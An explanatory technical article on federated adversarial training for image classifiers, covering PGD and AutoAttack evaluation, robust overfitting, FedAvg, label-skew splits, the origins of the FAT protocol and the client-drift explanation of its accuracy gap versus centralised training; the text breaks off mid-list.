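# Federated adversarial training: its origins and its accuracy cost compared with centralised training

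## Adversarial training, federated learning and how the accuracy loss is measured

Federated adversarial training trains one classifier across many data owners so that small, deliberate changes to its inputs do not easily fool it. It combines two techniques that developed separately. Adversarial training makes a model harder to fool by training it on manipulated inputs. Federated learning lets hospitals, banks or phone owners train a shared model while each keeps its own data. *FAT* (Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) first combined the two. The resulting models usually classify fewer inputs correctly than adversarially trained models that learned from the same data in one place. Measuring this loss takes care because two different losses are easily confused, and because the result depends on the attack used in the test.

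Most of the experiments concern image classification. The usual benchmark is CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs, 50,000 of them for training, in ten classes such as aeroplane, cat and truck.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a model misclassifies it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Christian Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing such inputs in image classification.

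A classifier with two inputs is enough to show how an adversarial attack works. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products, and outputs "class A" if the total is above zero and "class B" if it is below. Let the weights be 1 and -2 and the inputs be 0.5 and 0.1. The score is 0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3, so the output is A. Now suppose an attacker can change each input by at most 0.2. The attacker lowers the first input to 0.3 because its weight is positive, and raises the second to 0.3 because its weight is negative. The score becomes 0.3 - 0.6 = -0.3, and the output changes to B. No other change within the limit lowers the score further, since each input has already moved as far as allowed in the direction that reduces it.

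The score fell by 0.2 × (1 + 2) = 0.6, the limit times the sum of the weights' sizes. That sum grows with the number of inputs, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them (32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values each). If every weight had size 0.01, moving every input by 3 per cent of its range could shift the score by almost 1.

An $L_\infty$ limit lets no coordinate change by more than some amount ε. On CIFAR-10 the customary value is ε = 8/255, which lets the attacker shift each brightness value by up to eight levels on a scale from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner point out that no distance measure of this kind matches human perception perfectly. The federated studies have mostly used the $L_\infty$ limit anyway, which keeps their tests similar.

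### The min-max objective and PGD

In a neural network the worst change is harder to find, because the effect of moving one pixel depends on where all the others are. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the search for that change as part of the training problem itself:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

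Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an input and y for its correct label. The pair (x, y) comes from the data distribution 𝒟, and 𝔼 is the average over that distribution. L is the loss, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. δ is the change to the input, and 𝒮 is the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner maximum represents the attack, which finds the allowed change to each input that raises the loss most. The outer minimum represents training, which chooses the weights that minimise the average loss on the changed inputs. Without the inner maximum, the formula describes ordinary training.

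Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a real network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats one small move:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

$x^t$ is the altered input after t steps, and α is the step size. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which to move each coordinate to raise the loss, and sgn keeps only that direction, plus or minus. If a step carries a coordinate past the limit, the projection Π moves it back to the limit. In the two-input example with α = 0.05, every step lowers the first coordinate by 0.05 and raises the second by 0.05, which lowers the score by 0.15. Four steps take the score from 0.3 to -0.3. A fifth step would go past the limit, so the projection cancels it.

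For each batch of images, adversarial training runs PGD against the current model, then takes an ordinary training step on the altered images. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2/255, starting from a random point within the limit. Each training step therefore needs about eight gradient computations instead of one, which can be a problem when the model is trained on a phone.

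Their evidence that PGD comes close to the true maximum was experimental. They restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find a much higher loss. This conjecture has held up fairly well for models trained their way, but badly for some other defences.

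### Natural accuracy, robust accuracy and the choice of attack

Natural accuracy is the share of unchanged test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack has altered them. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the real value, because a better attack might succeed on inputs where the one used failed. A weaker attack gives a looser bound, so a robust accuracy figure means little unless the attack is named.

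Accuracy under a particular attack is an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, and the bound can be loose. The same CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on natural images, 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD.

The federated studies mostly report some selection from four tests:

- **FGSM**, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. On the two-input classifier it is exactly right. On a network the loss surface bends, and one long step often misses. Carlini and Wagner note that its inventors built it for speed.
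- **PGD-20** takes twenty small steps and corrects its direction at each one. It tests resistance to a persistent attacker who can read the model's weights.
- **CW**, after Carlini and Wagner, replaces the usual loss with a margin: the score of the strongest wrong class minus the score of the right class. The image is misclassified once the margin is positive. In these studies CW usually means PGD steps on that margin, a check on whether PGD-20 struggled because of its loss.
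- **AutoAttack** runs four different attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

Researchers test defences with CW and AutoAttack because some earlier defences looked strong but were not. Defensive distillation, a training method from 2016, cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded against it every time.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found the same problem with PGD. When a model's outputs are very large, the probability of the right class rounds to 1 and the gradient of the standard cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying a model's outputs by a large constant causes this without changing its predictions. One CIFAR-10 model with 81.30% natural accuracy had 79.67% robust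 accuracy under an improved PGD on cross-entropy, but 40.22% under AutoAttack.

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to need no tuning. It combines four attacks. Two are PGD variants that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that doesn't flatten when the model's outputs are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the model's prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses no gradients, so a flat loss doesn't stop it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for 48 of them, and more than ten points lower for 13. The model trained by Mądry and colleagues lost only three points, falling from 47.04% to 44.04%. Plain adversarial training is one of the few defences whose PGD results are roughly reliable, but the same can't be assumed for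 modified versions of it, including the federated remedies.

### Robust overfitting

Ordinary image classifiers tend to keep improving, or at least not get worse, when training continues past the point where they fit the training set, but adversarially trained ones get worse. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of each training step), then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting and found it on four datasets. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, robust accuracy fell by 22.8 points under an $L_\infty$ limit.

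Robust overfitting seems to depend on the attacker's strength. According to *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022), it is absent when ε is small and dominant when ε is large. The best remedy Rice and colleagues found was to stop training early or keep the best saved copy of the model. With that alone, plain PGD training matched most of the improved methods published after it.

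All of this happens with pooled data on one machine, so a late fall in robust accuracy during a federated run does not prove that federation caused it.

### One round of federated learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning at Google with phones in mind. The data holders are the clients, and a central server coordinates them. Training proceeds in rounds:

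1. The server picks some or all of the clients and sends them the current model.
2. Each client trains that model on its own data for a set number of passes, the local epochs.
3. Each client sends its new weights back. The data stays where it is.
4. The server combines the returned models into one, and the next round starts from the result.

The standard combining rule, federated averaging or FedAvg, is a weighted mean:

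$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w^{k}_{t+1}$$

K is the number of clients, $n_k$ the number of examples client k holds, n the total across clients, and $w^{k}_{t+1}$ the model that client k returns. Suppose one client has 600 examples and returns the value 1.0 for some weight, while another has 400 examples and returns 2.0. The server's new value is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 2.0 = 1.4. The server computes this weighted average separately for every weight in the network.

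If all clients take part and each takes a single step using all its data, averaging their models gives the same result as one step on the pooled data, because the weighted mean of the clients' gradients is the pooled gradient. This also holds for adversarial examples, provided all clients build them against the model the server has just sent, because the worst change to an image depends only on the image and the model. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning*, write the pooled adversarial loss as the weighted sum of the clients' losses. Federated and centralised adversarial training therefore have the same objective, so any drop in accuracy has to come from how the clients optimise it, or from clients that lack the resources for adversarial training.

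In practice, clients take many training steps between rounds of averaging because sending models is slow. McMahan and colleagues assumed an upload speed of 1 megabyte per second or less, and they cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 by having clients do more local training in each round. A client with 600 examples, batches of 50 and 20 local epochs takes 240 steps before it sends its model back to the server. Over those steps the clients' models move apart, which researchers call client drift.

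McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging separately trained models works, using two small digit-recognition networks, each trained on 600 examples. When the networks started from different random weights, the averaged model was far worse than either network. When they started from the same weights, it was much better than both. FedAvg relies on the second result, since every round begins from a shared model. In that test, however, each network was trained on a random sample of the same data.

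### IID data, non-IID data and label skew

Clients' data is IID (independent and identically distributed) when each client holds a random sample of the whole dataset. A client's loss then equals, on average, the loss over everyone's data, so training on it tends to reduce the overall loss too. When clients' data differs systematically, it is non-IID, and a client's loss can be an arbitrarily poor approximation of the overall loss. Real clients' data is nearly always non-IID, because a phone holds its owner's photographs and a clinic holds its own patients' scans.

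The federated adversarial training studies concentrate on label skew, in which clients hold different proportions of the classes. *CalFAT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) defines label skew as the case where label frequencies differ between clients but the inputs within each class follow the same distribution at every client. Two clinics that use the same scanner fit this definition if one sees a much higher proportion of fractures. If the clinics had different scanners, so that the same fracture looked different at each, their data would be non-IID in another way.

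Researchers rarely have naturally skewed data with a pooled version to compare against, so they split a benchmark dataset unevenly, commonly in one of two ways.

Zhu and colleagues use a fixed skew percentage s. They divide the classes equally among K clients, and each client receives (100 - (K - 1) × s)% of the images in its own classes and s% of those in every other class. With five clients and s = 2, a client gets 92% of the images in two of the CIFAR-10 classes (9,200 images) and 2% of the images in each of the other eight (800 images in total).

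For each class, Chen and colleagues draw a random list of shares that add up to one from a Dirichlet distribution, and divide that class's images among the clients accordingly. A parameter β sets how uneven the shares are. When β is large, every client gets about the same share of every class, and when it is small, one or two clients get most of a class and some may get almost none of it. Their default β is 0.1, which they describe as highly skewed.

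The two settings can be roughly compared by the probability that two random images of the same class belong to the same client. With five clients, this is 20% for an even split, about 85% for s = 2, and about 73% on average for β = 0.1. The Dirichlet split also gives clients different amounts of data, while the fixed-percentage split gives them equal amounts. Accuracies from the two settings should not go in the same column of a table.

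### Two costs and one subtraction

Adversarial training lowers natural accuracy even when all the data is in one place. The wide network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 reached 95.2% on natural images with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training, a loss of 7.9 points. This is partly because separating whole neighbourhoods of points takes a more complicated boundary, and hence a bigger network, than separating the points themselves. When they trained very small networks against PGD, some ended up giving the same answer for every image.

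The further loss from spreading the training across clients is the federated gap. It is the accuracy of centralised adversarial training minus the accuracy of federated adversarial training, in percentage points:

$$G_{\text{natural}} = A_{\text{natural}}(\text{centralised}) - A_{\text{natural}}(\text{federated})$$

$$G_{\text{robust}} = A_{\text{robust}}(\text{centralised}) - A_{\text{robust}}(\text{federated})$$

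Both robust accuracies must come from the same attack. A positive gap means federation cost something.

Zhu and colleagues adversarially trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, once on pooled data and once with plain federated adversarial training (FedAvg with adversarial training on every client and no other modification). The federated run had five clients, label skew and ten local epochs per round.

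| Test | Centralised | Federated, label skew | Federated gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 66.47% | 57.45% | 9.02 |
| FGSM | 47.68% | 39.44% | 8.24 |
| PGD-20 | 38.18% | 32.58% | 5.60 |
| CW | 37.04% | 30.52% | 6.52 |
| AutoAttack | 34.48% | 29.20% | 5.28 |

The robust gap ranges from 5.28 to 8.24 points, depending on the attack. The natural gap is larger, at 9.02 points, but robust accuracy is lower to begin with, so the relative losses can be similar. The natural gap is 14% of the centralised natural accuracy, and the 5.28-point gap is 15% of the centralised accuracy under AutoAttack. On IID data in the same study, the federated model's natural accuracy was 2.88 points higher than the centralised model's. Small differences may be noise, since natural accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.68 points across repeated federated runs on the skewed data.

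Papers often use a different comparison instead. Chen and colleagues, for example, plot the natural accuracy of several federated adversarial methods against that of ordinary federated learning. This is a fair measure of what a user gives up for robustness, but it includes the loss from adversarial training as well as any loss from federation, so treating it as the federated gap overstates the loss caused by federation.

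The centralised baseline needs the same scrutiny. Zhu and colleagues' centralised network reaches 66.47% accuracy on natural images, while Mądry and colleagues' reaches 87.3% on the same dataset because it is far larger. That difference is more than twice the natural gap in the table, so subtracting one paper's federated result from another's centralised result gives mostly the difference between networks. Measuring the models at different stages of training can distort the result as much. If a study takes the centralised model at its best epoch and the federated model at its last round, the gap includes robust overfitting, which Rice and colleagues measured at 8.2 points on CIFAR-10, more than the entire PGD-20 gap here.

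## How adversarial training was brought into federated learning

Giulio Zizzo, Ambrish Rawat, Mathieu Sinn and Beat Buesser of IBM Research published *FAT* in December 2020. They believed it was the first study of its kind, and later papers mostly support this. *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022) names them as the first to consider adversarial training in federated learning, and Chen and colleagues also trace the concept to them. However, other researchers had already described the problem, and one group had already run adversarial training on federated clients as a baseline for a different method.

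### Forerunners

Peter Kairouz, Brendan McMahan and many co-authors raised the question in their survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019). They pointed out that federated learning makes attacks easier because the server sends the whole model to its clients. A malicious client can therefore compute gradients on the model and run an attack such as PGD directly, whereas someone attacking an ordinary online service may see only the model's answers.

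Adversarial training was the obvious defence, since it generally gives some protection against attackers with this much access, and many of the alternatives had turned out to be superficial. Kairouz and colleagues doubted that it would transfer easily. A model can need many passes over the data to become robust, but in a large network of phones each image may enter training only a few times. Adversarial training had also been developed mainly for IID data. The limit ε is hard to choose even when the data is visible, and harder when nobody may inspect it. Generating adversarial examples also uses memory and power on the client's device. Kairouz and colleagues ran no experiments on these problems, but two of them, uneven data and weak devices, later became full explanations of the accuracy loss.

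Reisizadeh, Farnia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Federated Learning*, came closer in June 2020 while working on a different problem. Photographs from different phones differ because the cameras do, in contrast, brightness and blur. Reisizadeh and colleagues modelled this as an affine shift, which multiplies the pixel values by a matrix and then adds a constant to each. If a camera raises contrast by 10 per cent and brightness by 0.05, a pixel of 0.5 becomes 0.60 and a pixel of 0.2 becomes 0.27. They trained the model against the worst shift each client could suffer:

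$$\min_{w}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\Lambda^i,\,\delta^i}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell\big(f_w(\Lambda^i x^i_j+\delta^i),\,y^i_j\big)$$

Here n clients hold m images each, $x^i_j$ is image j on client i and $y^i_j$ its label, $f_w$ is the model with weights w, and ℓ is the loss. $\Lambda^i$ and $\delta^i$ are the matrix and the constants for client i, and both must stay close to values that would leave the images unchanged. The maximum is outside the sum over images, so each client looks for a single distortion that maximises the total loss on its images. In the objective of Mądry and colleagues, the maximum is inside the average, so each image gets its own worst-case change.

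In their experiments, they split CIFAR-10 across ten clients with 5,000 images each and compared their method with three baselines. In one baseline, distributed PGD, each client built adversarial examples from its own images with ten PGD steps and trained on them. This was federated adversarial training, though not under that name, six months before *FAT*. The adversarial changes were limited in $L_2$ norm, which caps the overall length of the change instead of the change to each coordinate. Under PGD attacks, the model trained against camera distortions was about as robust as the PGD-trained model in almost every test, and it trained four times as fast.

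Reisizadeh and colleagues had no reason to measure how much accuracy federated training loses compared with centralised training. All three of their baselines ran on the ten clients, so there is no centralised result for comparison. In their FedAvg baseline, the server averaged after every gradient step. If distributed PGD followed the same schedule, the clients' models had hardly any time to diverge.

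In the same month, Song, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *FDA3*, proposed a cloud system through which industrial devices pool their defences against different kinds of adversarial attack. The goal was a model that resists more attacks than one adversarially trained against a single attack.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2020) released *Adversarial Robustness through Bias Variance Decomposition* on 18 September 2020. *Robust Decentralized Learning for Neural Networks* (2020), an abstract of the same date by Zhou and co-authors, proposes adversarial training to protect against corrupted updates that reach the server. By the 2022 revision, the aim was to defend against adversarial examples at test time.

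Zhou and colleagues moved the attack from the clients to the server. The server keeps a small labelled set of images that it shares with the clients, 64 for the digit dataset MNIST and 30 for CIFAR-10. Clients send back their weights and their models' gradients on the shared images. The server uses the gradients to build adversarial versions of those images, and sends these out with the next model. Each client then trains on its own unchanged images and the altered shared ones.

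The server alters each image to raise the sum of two quantities, the bias and the variance. The bias is the clients' average loss on the image. The variance is the entropy of their average prediction, which is high when they disagree or are all unsure. Suppose two clients classify an image of a cat and there are only two classes. If both give "cat" a probability of 0.9, the bias is 0.11 and the variance 0.33. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the bias rises to 1.20 and the variance to 0.69. Raising the sum therefore favours images on which the clients' models disagree. In practice, Zhou and colleagues gave the variance a weight of only 0.01 relative to the bias, so it added little to the sum.

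The method needs representative labelled data on the server, which ordinary federated learning doesn't assume. In the 2022 revision, Zhou and colleagues include purely local adversarial training as a baseline and note that it uses the same idea as *FAT*. They object that it takes a lot of clients' resources and that the model becomes vulnerable to strong attacks as the rounds go on.

Who first combined adversarial training with federated learning depends on what counts as combining them. *Certifiably-Robust Federated Adversarial Learning via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) cites both Zhou and Zizzo for putting adversarial training into the clients' local steps. This is only half right for Zhou, whose clients train on adversarial examples made by the server. Reisizadeh and colleagues were the first to run adversarial training on the clients, but as a baseline. Zizzo and colleagues seem to have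 been the first to study it in its own right and compare it with training on pooled data. They cite the survey by Kairouz and colleagues but none of the three 2020 papers, so they may not have known about those papers.

### The protocol

*FAT* keeps the ordinary federated round and changes only the clients' local training. For every minibatch of N images, the client runs PGD on K of them and leaves the other N − K unchanged. It then computes the gradient

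$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\nabla_{\theta}\,\mathcal{L}\big(x^{(i)}_{\text{adv}},\,y^{(i)};\theta\big)\;+\sum_{i=K+1}^{N}\nabla_{\theta}\,\mathcal{L}\big(x^{(i)},\,y^{(i)};\theta\big)$$

where $x^{(i)}_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacked version of image i. After its local training the client sends its weights or gradients to the server, which averages them.

The ratio K/N is the share of images that are adversarial. At 1, every image is adversarial, as in the training that Mądry and colleagues used. At 0, the formula describes ordinary federated learning. In between, the client minimises a weighted sum of the average losses on attacked and unchanged images. With K/N = 0.8, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 respectively.

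The ratio also determines much of the client's computation. With a minibatch of 10 images, K = 8 and 40 PGD steps, the attack needs 320 gradient computations, one per attacked image per step. The training step adds 10 more. Ordinary training needs only those 10, so the client does 33 times the work.

In Zizzo's protocol, every selected client mixes attacked and unchanged images within its own minibatches. Some later accounts wrongly say that only some of the clients do adversarial training, but Chen and colleagues describe the protocol correctly when they reuse it under the name MixFAT. Junyuan Hong and colleagues found that some clients can skip adversarial training altogether, and Zizzo credits them with this finding in later work.

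The name federated adversarial training (FAT) no longer implies the mixture. In *SAFE* (2026), a paper on federated learning for brain-computer interfaces, FAT means that clients generate adversarial examples from their own data, train on them, and send their models to the server, which combines them. *SAFE* uses the single-step FGSM attack to limit the load on weak devices, whereas Zizzo and colleagues used 10 to 40 steps of PGD.

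### An idealised test with 51 clients

Zizzo and colleagues first tested the protocol under favourable conditions. They divided MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 equally among 51 clients. All 51 took part in every round, and K/N was 0.5. The number of clients and the practice of sending an update after a single batch came from an earlier study of malicious participants.

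| Dataset | Robust, centralised | Robust, federated | Robust gap (points) | Natural, centralised | Natural, federated | Natural gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.76% | 90.92% | 1.84 | 99.15% | 99.09% | 0.06 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 80.35% | 69.41% | 10.94 | 89.33% | 88.67% | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | 38.58% | 35.59% | 2.99 | 75.20% | 70.29% | 4.91 |

The paper describes these drops as modest, which is fair for MNIST and perhaps for CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, however, the share of images on which the attack fools the model rises by more than half, from 19.65% to 30.59%, while natural accuracy barely changes. On CIFAR-10, natural accuracy falls more than robust accuracy. Nothing in the set-up explains why the three datasets behave so differently.

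The gaps are a little surprising, because sending updates after one batch is close to the single-step case, in which federation doesn't reduce accuracy. The setup differed from that case in two ways. First, the clients used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step according to that weight's recent gradients, so averaging their steps isn't the same as taking one step on the combined data. Second, 51 clients with batches of 64 (the size on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST) together use 3,264 images for each update of the shared model. A federated pass over the 60,000 MNIST training images therefore gives about 18 updates, against more than 900 for a centralised run with batches of 64. Zizzo and colleagues don't give the centralised batch size, so it's hard to know how much this difference matters.

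The attack on Fashion-MNIST was also rather weak. It took 15 steps of size 0.01 within a limit of 0.15. If it started from the unchanged image, a pixel could reach the limit only if every step moved it in the same direction. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 attacks had more steps than they needed to reach their limits. Both robust accuracy figures for Fashion-MNIST may be too high, though it isn't clear that the gap between them is too large.

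Zizzo and colleagues then tested what happens when some of the same 51 clients are malicious, using only MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They replaced the plain average with three rules designed to resist outliers: Krum, which keeps the one update closest to its neighbours; trimmed mean, which keeps only the values near the median for each weight; and Bulyan, which applies both in turn. Even with no attacker, Krum lowered robust accuracy on MNIST from 90.92% to 81.82%, and trimmed mean lowered natural accuracy on Fashion-MNIST from 88.67% to 85.07%. With 24 malicious clients, robust accuracy under trimmed mean peaked at 46.20% on MNIST and then fell quickly. Bulyan did best, with 79.01% on MNIST and 60.09% on Fashion-MNIST, but it faced only 12 malicious clients, the most it is designed to tolerate. Under Krum, malicious clients could install a model that scored 81.99% on MNIST against standard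 PGD but 0.29% against a modified attack, so a server that ran only the standard test would have accepted a model with almost no robustness. In Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues' *Certified Federated Adversarial Training* (2021), the server guards against such models by computing mathematical guarantees of robustness on held-out images and rejecting updates that score badly.

The runs without attackers also repeat the idealised test with different ways of combining the models. On Fashion-MNIST, robust accuracy was 69.41% with plain averaging, 69.07% with trimmed mean, 69.97% with Bulyan and 70.02% with Krum. These results are within a point of one another and about ten points below the centralised model, so the Fashion-MNIST gap is probably not an accident of one run. On MNIST, trimmed mean reached 92.82% and Bulyan 92.71%, about the same as the centralised model's 92.76%. The MNIST gap of 1.84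 points either disappears with a different averaging rule or was within the noise to begin with.

All these federated scores come from the point in training when robust accuracy was highest. The paper doesn't say whether the centralised scores do too. If they come from the end of training, robust overfitting would have lowered them and made the federated gap look smaller than it is.

### A realistic test with 3,500 users

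Zizzo and colleagues also used FE-MNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters from LEAF, a collection of benchmarks that imitate real federated data. FE-MNIST has 3,500 users and 62 classes (the ten digits and the letters in upper and lower case). LEAF groups the images by writer, so the data is non-IID in handwriting as well as in which characters each user has.

In each of 2,500 rounds, three users trained for one local epoch in minibatches of 10. The attack used up to 40 steps of size 0.01, with a perturbation limit of 0.3. Over the whole run, each user trained about twice on average. If the server picks users at random, roughly 12 per cent never take part. Kairouz and colleagues had worried about this situation, because adversarial training needs many passes over the data.

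Training was at first unstable and failed to converge when K/N, the proportion of adversarial examples in each minibatch, was set to the usual 0.5 or 1.0. Earlier work on centralised adversarial training had found that it helps to begin with few adversarial examples, so Zizzo and colleagues set K/N to 0.1 for the first 200 rounds and then raised it. They tried final values from 0.5 to 0.9, and 0.8 worked best. Waiting until round 400 to raise K/N slowed convergence considerably, and so did larger minibatches.

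| Training on FE-MNIST | Robust accuracy | Natural accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Federated, no adversarial training | 0.0% | 82.61% |
| Federated, K/N 0.1 then 0.5 | 27.68% | 74.81% |
| Federated, K/N 0.1 then 0.8 | 33.69% | 72.28% |
| Centralised adversarial training | 37.21% | 82.11% |

With the best schedule, the federated model trails the centralised one by 3.52 points in robust accuracy and 9.83 in natural accuracy, meaning accuracy on unchanged images. Zizzo and colleagues concluded that federated training can reach robustness comparable to centralised training. The robust figures support that, but the loss in natural accuracy is larger. Raising the final ratio from 0.5 to 0.8 gained 6.01 points of robust accuracy and lost 2.53 of natural accuracy, and neither adversarially trained federated model came within seven points of the centralised one in natural accuracy.

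The centralised run on FE-MNIST was also unstable at ratios of 0.5 and 1.0, and Zizzo and colleagues had to start it at 0.1 too. The instability therefore comes from the dataset and the attack, or from adversarial training itself, rather than from federation.

The last two rows also differ in more than whether training was federated. The centralised run used Adam, while the federated clients used plain stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.004. Adam often makes faster progress than plain gradient descent with a small fixed rate, so the optimiser may explain some of the gap. The paper gives the centralised run's starting ratio but not its final one. A lower ratio favours natural accuracy over robust accuracy, so if the centralised run ended below 0.8, that alone would widen the gap in natural accuracy. The paper also reports no centralised model without adversarial training,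 so it is unclear whether the 82.61% of ordinary federated learning already includes a loss from federation.

A longer test casts more doubt on the robust figures. When Zizzo and colleagues attacked the FE-MNIST models with 100 PGD steps and 40 random restarts, robust accuracy fell by a further 10 to 20 points for all of them, including the centralised model. They had not expected so large a fall and could not explain it. The model of Mądry and colleagues lost only about three points under AutoAttack. Zizzo and colleagues give only the range, not the new figure for each model, so the robust gap of about 3.5 points could have widened or reversed. If the federated model lost 20 points and the centralised one 10, the federated model would be about 13.5 points behind. If the losses were the other way round, it would be about 6.5 points ahead. The natural accuracy gap of 9.83 points is more reliable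 because it doesn't depend on the attack.

Accuracy also varied a good deal between users' test images, which the averages don't show. Users whose ordinary images the model classified well tended to have better robust accuracy too, so a user with unusual handwriting could get a model that is worse on both measures.

Zizzo and colleagues found the schedule that worked on FE-MNIST by training repeatedly with different ratios of adversarial examples and different switching points. A company with data on thousands of phones often can't do this, because it can't look at the data and each trial requires another full training run across its users' devices. Zizzo and colleagues acknowledged this problem and reported that results depended heavily on such settings in all their experiments. They singled out the ratio of adversarial examples and the amount of local computation that clients do in each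 round. Devansh Shah and colleagues, who cite *FAT* as concurrent work, examined the effect of local computation in 2021.

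## The view that long local training pulls the clients' models apart

In *Adversarial training in communication constrained federated learning* (2021), Shah, Dube and colleagues attributed the accuracy loss to the number of local epochs. They argued that the more passes a client makes over its own data before the server averages the models, the further the clients' models move apart and the worse their average becomes. If they are right, averaging more often should recover the accuracy, but the clients would have to send their models more often.

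### Client drift in ordinary federated learning

Drift also occurs without adversarial training. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *SCAFFOLD*, attributed it to each client's loss having its own minimum. During local training, each client's model moves towards its own minimum, so the averaged model moves towards the mean of these minima, which is usually not the minimum of the overall loss.

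A model with a single weight w shows the effect. Let one client's loss be ½w², which is lowest at 0, and the other's 4.5(w − 1)², which is lowest at 1. Their total is lowest at 0.9, closer to 1 because the second client's loss is steeper. With a learning rate of 0.1, each local step moves the first client's weight a tenth of the remaining distance to 0 and the second client's nine tenths of the remaining distance to 1. If the server averages the weights after every step, the result settles at 0.9. If it averages after every 10 steps, the result settles at 0.61, and after every 50 steps at 0.50, halfway between the two clients' minima. More rounds don't bring it closer to 0.9.

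Karimireddy and colleagues proved that drift persists even when every client takes part and uses all its data for each step. Smaller steps reduce drift but require more rounds of training. Clients with IID data drift much less because their losses are lowest at nearly the same point.

### Five clients and one local epoch

Shah and colleagues trained with 2, 5 and 10 clients, all of which took part in every round. They trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, Network-in-Network (NIN) and VGG-9. On EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, they used a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. The attack was ten-step PGD, with ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on EMNIST. They report no results for AutoAttack or CW.

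For the non-IID runs, they devised the fixed-percentage split that Zhu and colleagues later borrowed. On CIFAR-10 they set the skew percentage s to 1 for two clients and 2 for five or ten. With two clients, each holds 99% of the images in five classes and 1% of the rest. With ten, each holds 82% of one class and 2% of each of the other nine. Each client's data is therefore concentrated in fewer classes as clients are added, so the ten-client results reflect more skew as well as more clients.

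With five clients and one local epoch per round, adversarial training gave these accuracies (natural / robust, in per cent):

| Network | Centralised | Federated, IID | Federated, non-IID | Gap on non-IID data (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 75 / 42 | 74.5 / 42 | 67 / 36 | 8 / 6 |
| VGG-9, CIFAR-10 | 75 / 44 | 75 / 44 | 68.5 / 36 | 6.5 / 8 |
| Small network, EMNIST | 84.5 / 72 | 84 / 72 | 84 / 58 | 0.5 / 14 |

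The federated models matched the centralised ones to within half a point on IID data but lost 6 to 14 points of robust accuracy on skewed data. Ordinary federated training also lost natural accuracy on the same skewed split, so adversarial training can't be the only cause. The EMNIST model is the oddest case because it lost 14 points of robust accuracy but almost no natural accuracy.

Long local training could still explain the accuracy loss in these runs, even though they used only one local epoch, the fewest in the study. In one epoch, a client with 10,000 images and batches of 32 takes 313 steps before it sends its model back. Averaging after every step would in principle match pooled training, so the loss has to arise during those 313 steps. The IID clients took just as many steps and lost almost no accuracy. The strongest form of the view is therefore that local steps reduce accuracy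 when the clients' data differ, and that more steps reduce it further.

### How adversarial examples could add to the drift

Shah and colleagues first checked that averaging works for adversarially trained models. Two clients started from the same weights and trained on IID parts of CIFAR-10. On the whole training set, the averaged model had a much lower loss than either client's model, for both natural and adversarial images. McMahan and colleagues had found the same for ordinary training.

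They then proposed a way for adversarial training to widen the drift on non-IID data:

1. At the start of a round, every client has the same model, so all of them would alter a given image in the same way.
2. Each client trains on its own images, and the models begin to differ.
3. Each client builds its next adversarial examples against its own changed model, so the examples fit that model and that client's data.
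4. Training on these examples moves the models further apart, which makes the next examples differ more.

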